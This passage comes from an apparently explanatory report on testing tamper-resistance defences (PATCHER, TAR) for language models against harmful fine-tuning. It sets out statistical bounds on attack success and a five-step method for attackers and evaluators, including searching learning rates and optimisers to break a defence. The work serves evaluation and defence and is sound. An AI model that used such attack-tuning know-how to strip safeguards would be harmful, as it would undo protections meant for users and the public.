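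The paper acknowledges PATCHER's weaknesses to changes in learning rate, optimiser and loss, and suggests training against a wider range of simulated attacks. It also proves two theorems, which bound the error in the defender's training signal but don't establish a minimum effort for the attacker. The evidence supports the modest claim that PATCHER makes many standard attacks on fairly small models less successful. This could help a company whose customers sometimes fine-tune on unsafe data by accident. Most of the adaptive tests changed ordinary settings, so they are weaker evidence of how PATCHER would perform against an attacker who studies it and designs an attack around it.

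### How many failures are enough

A developer may want to claim that an attack rarely works, which takes more runs than most papers report. Suppose that the attack's true success rate is p, and that a tester runs it n times with new random choices each time. The probability that every run fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit on p at 95 per cent confidence, set this probability equal to 0.05 and solve:

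p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failed runs, with no successes | Highest success rate still consistent with them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three failures in a row are consistent with an attack that succeeds more than half the time. To claim a success rate of at most 5 per cent, the tester needs 59 runs with no successes. If each run took as long as those of Zloczower and colleagues, training for all 59 would cost about $220 at $2 per GPU hour, so cost is not a good reason to stop at three.

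These limits apply only to the attack that the tester repeated. Repeating it with 59 random seeds shows how much luck matters for one learning rate, dataset and optimiser. TAR withstood every run at the smallest of the five learning rates compared earlier, so a tester might have recorded 59 failures there and missed the successful attacks at higher rates. A bug in the training program that makes one run fail will also probably make all 59 fail.

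Drawing the settings at random as well doesn't solve this. Fifty-nine failures would then show that at most 5 per cent of the settings in that pool work, weighted by how often the tester draws them. An attacker needs only one setting that works and will look for it deliberately. For the same reason, the 72 runs by Zloczower and colleagues are single runs of 72 different experiments, not repetitions of one.

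A tester can cover a short list of attacks by running each one repeatedly. Each attack needs more runs than it would if tested alone, because every additional limit claimed on a success rate is another chance to be wrong. If each of ten attacks fails in all 104 of its runs (1,040 in total), the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that every one of the ten succeeds at most 5 per cent of the time. That claim does not cover attacks outside the list.

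### Judging a published claim

A reader can check a published claim in five steps, and a developer can follow the same steps before making one.

1. Fix the defence. Identify the exact file that the developer released, and measure its ordinary abilities before any attack. If the developer later releases a changed version, as TAR's developers did, testing has to start again.

2. Name the attack family and the budget. Qi and colleagues compare this to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or a longer attempt. A safeguard claim should be as specific about data, optimisers, preparation, direct changes to the weights and the number of attempts.

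3. Tune the attack to the defence. Search over learning rates and schedules, try more than one training program, and look at why failed runs failed. Attack an undefended model with equal effort. After choosing the best attack, run it again with new random seeds and score it on new questions, to check that it didn't win by luck.

4. Plot harm and capability against the attacker's cost. Zloczower and colleagues cite advice from research on adversarial examples to check that doubling the number of attack steps doesn't increase success, since few realistic attackers can afford 100 steps but not 1,000. If harm is still rising when the budget runs out, the developer has probably measured a delay. Score the answers with at least two graders.

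5. Report the cheapest success, including the cost of preparation and failed attempts. If it falls within the budget, the claim is false, whatever the average over other attacks. If no attack succeeded, report how many times each one ran, the highest success rate still consistent with those failures, and the largest budget that anyone tried.
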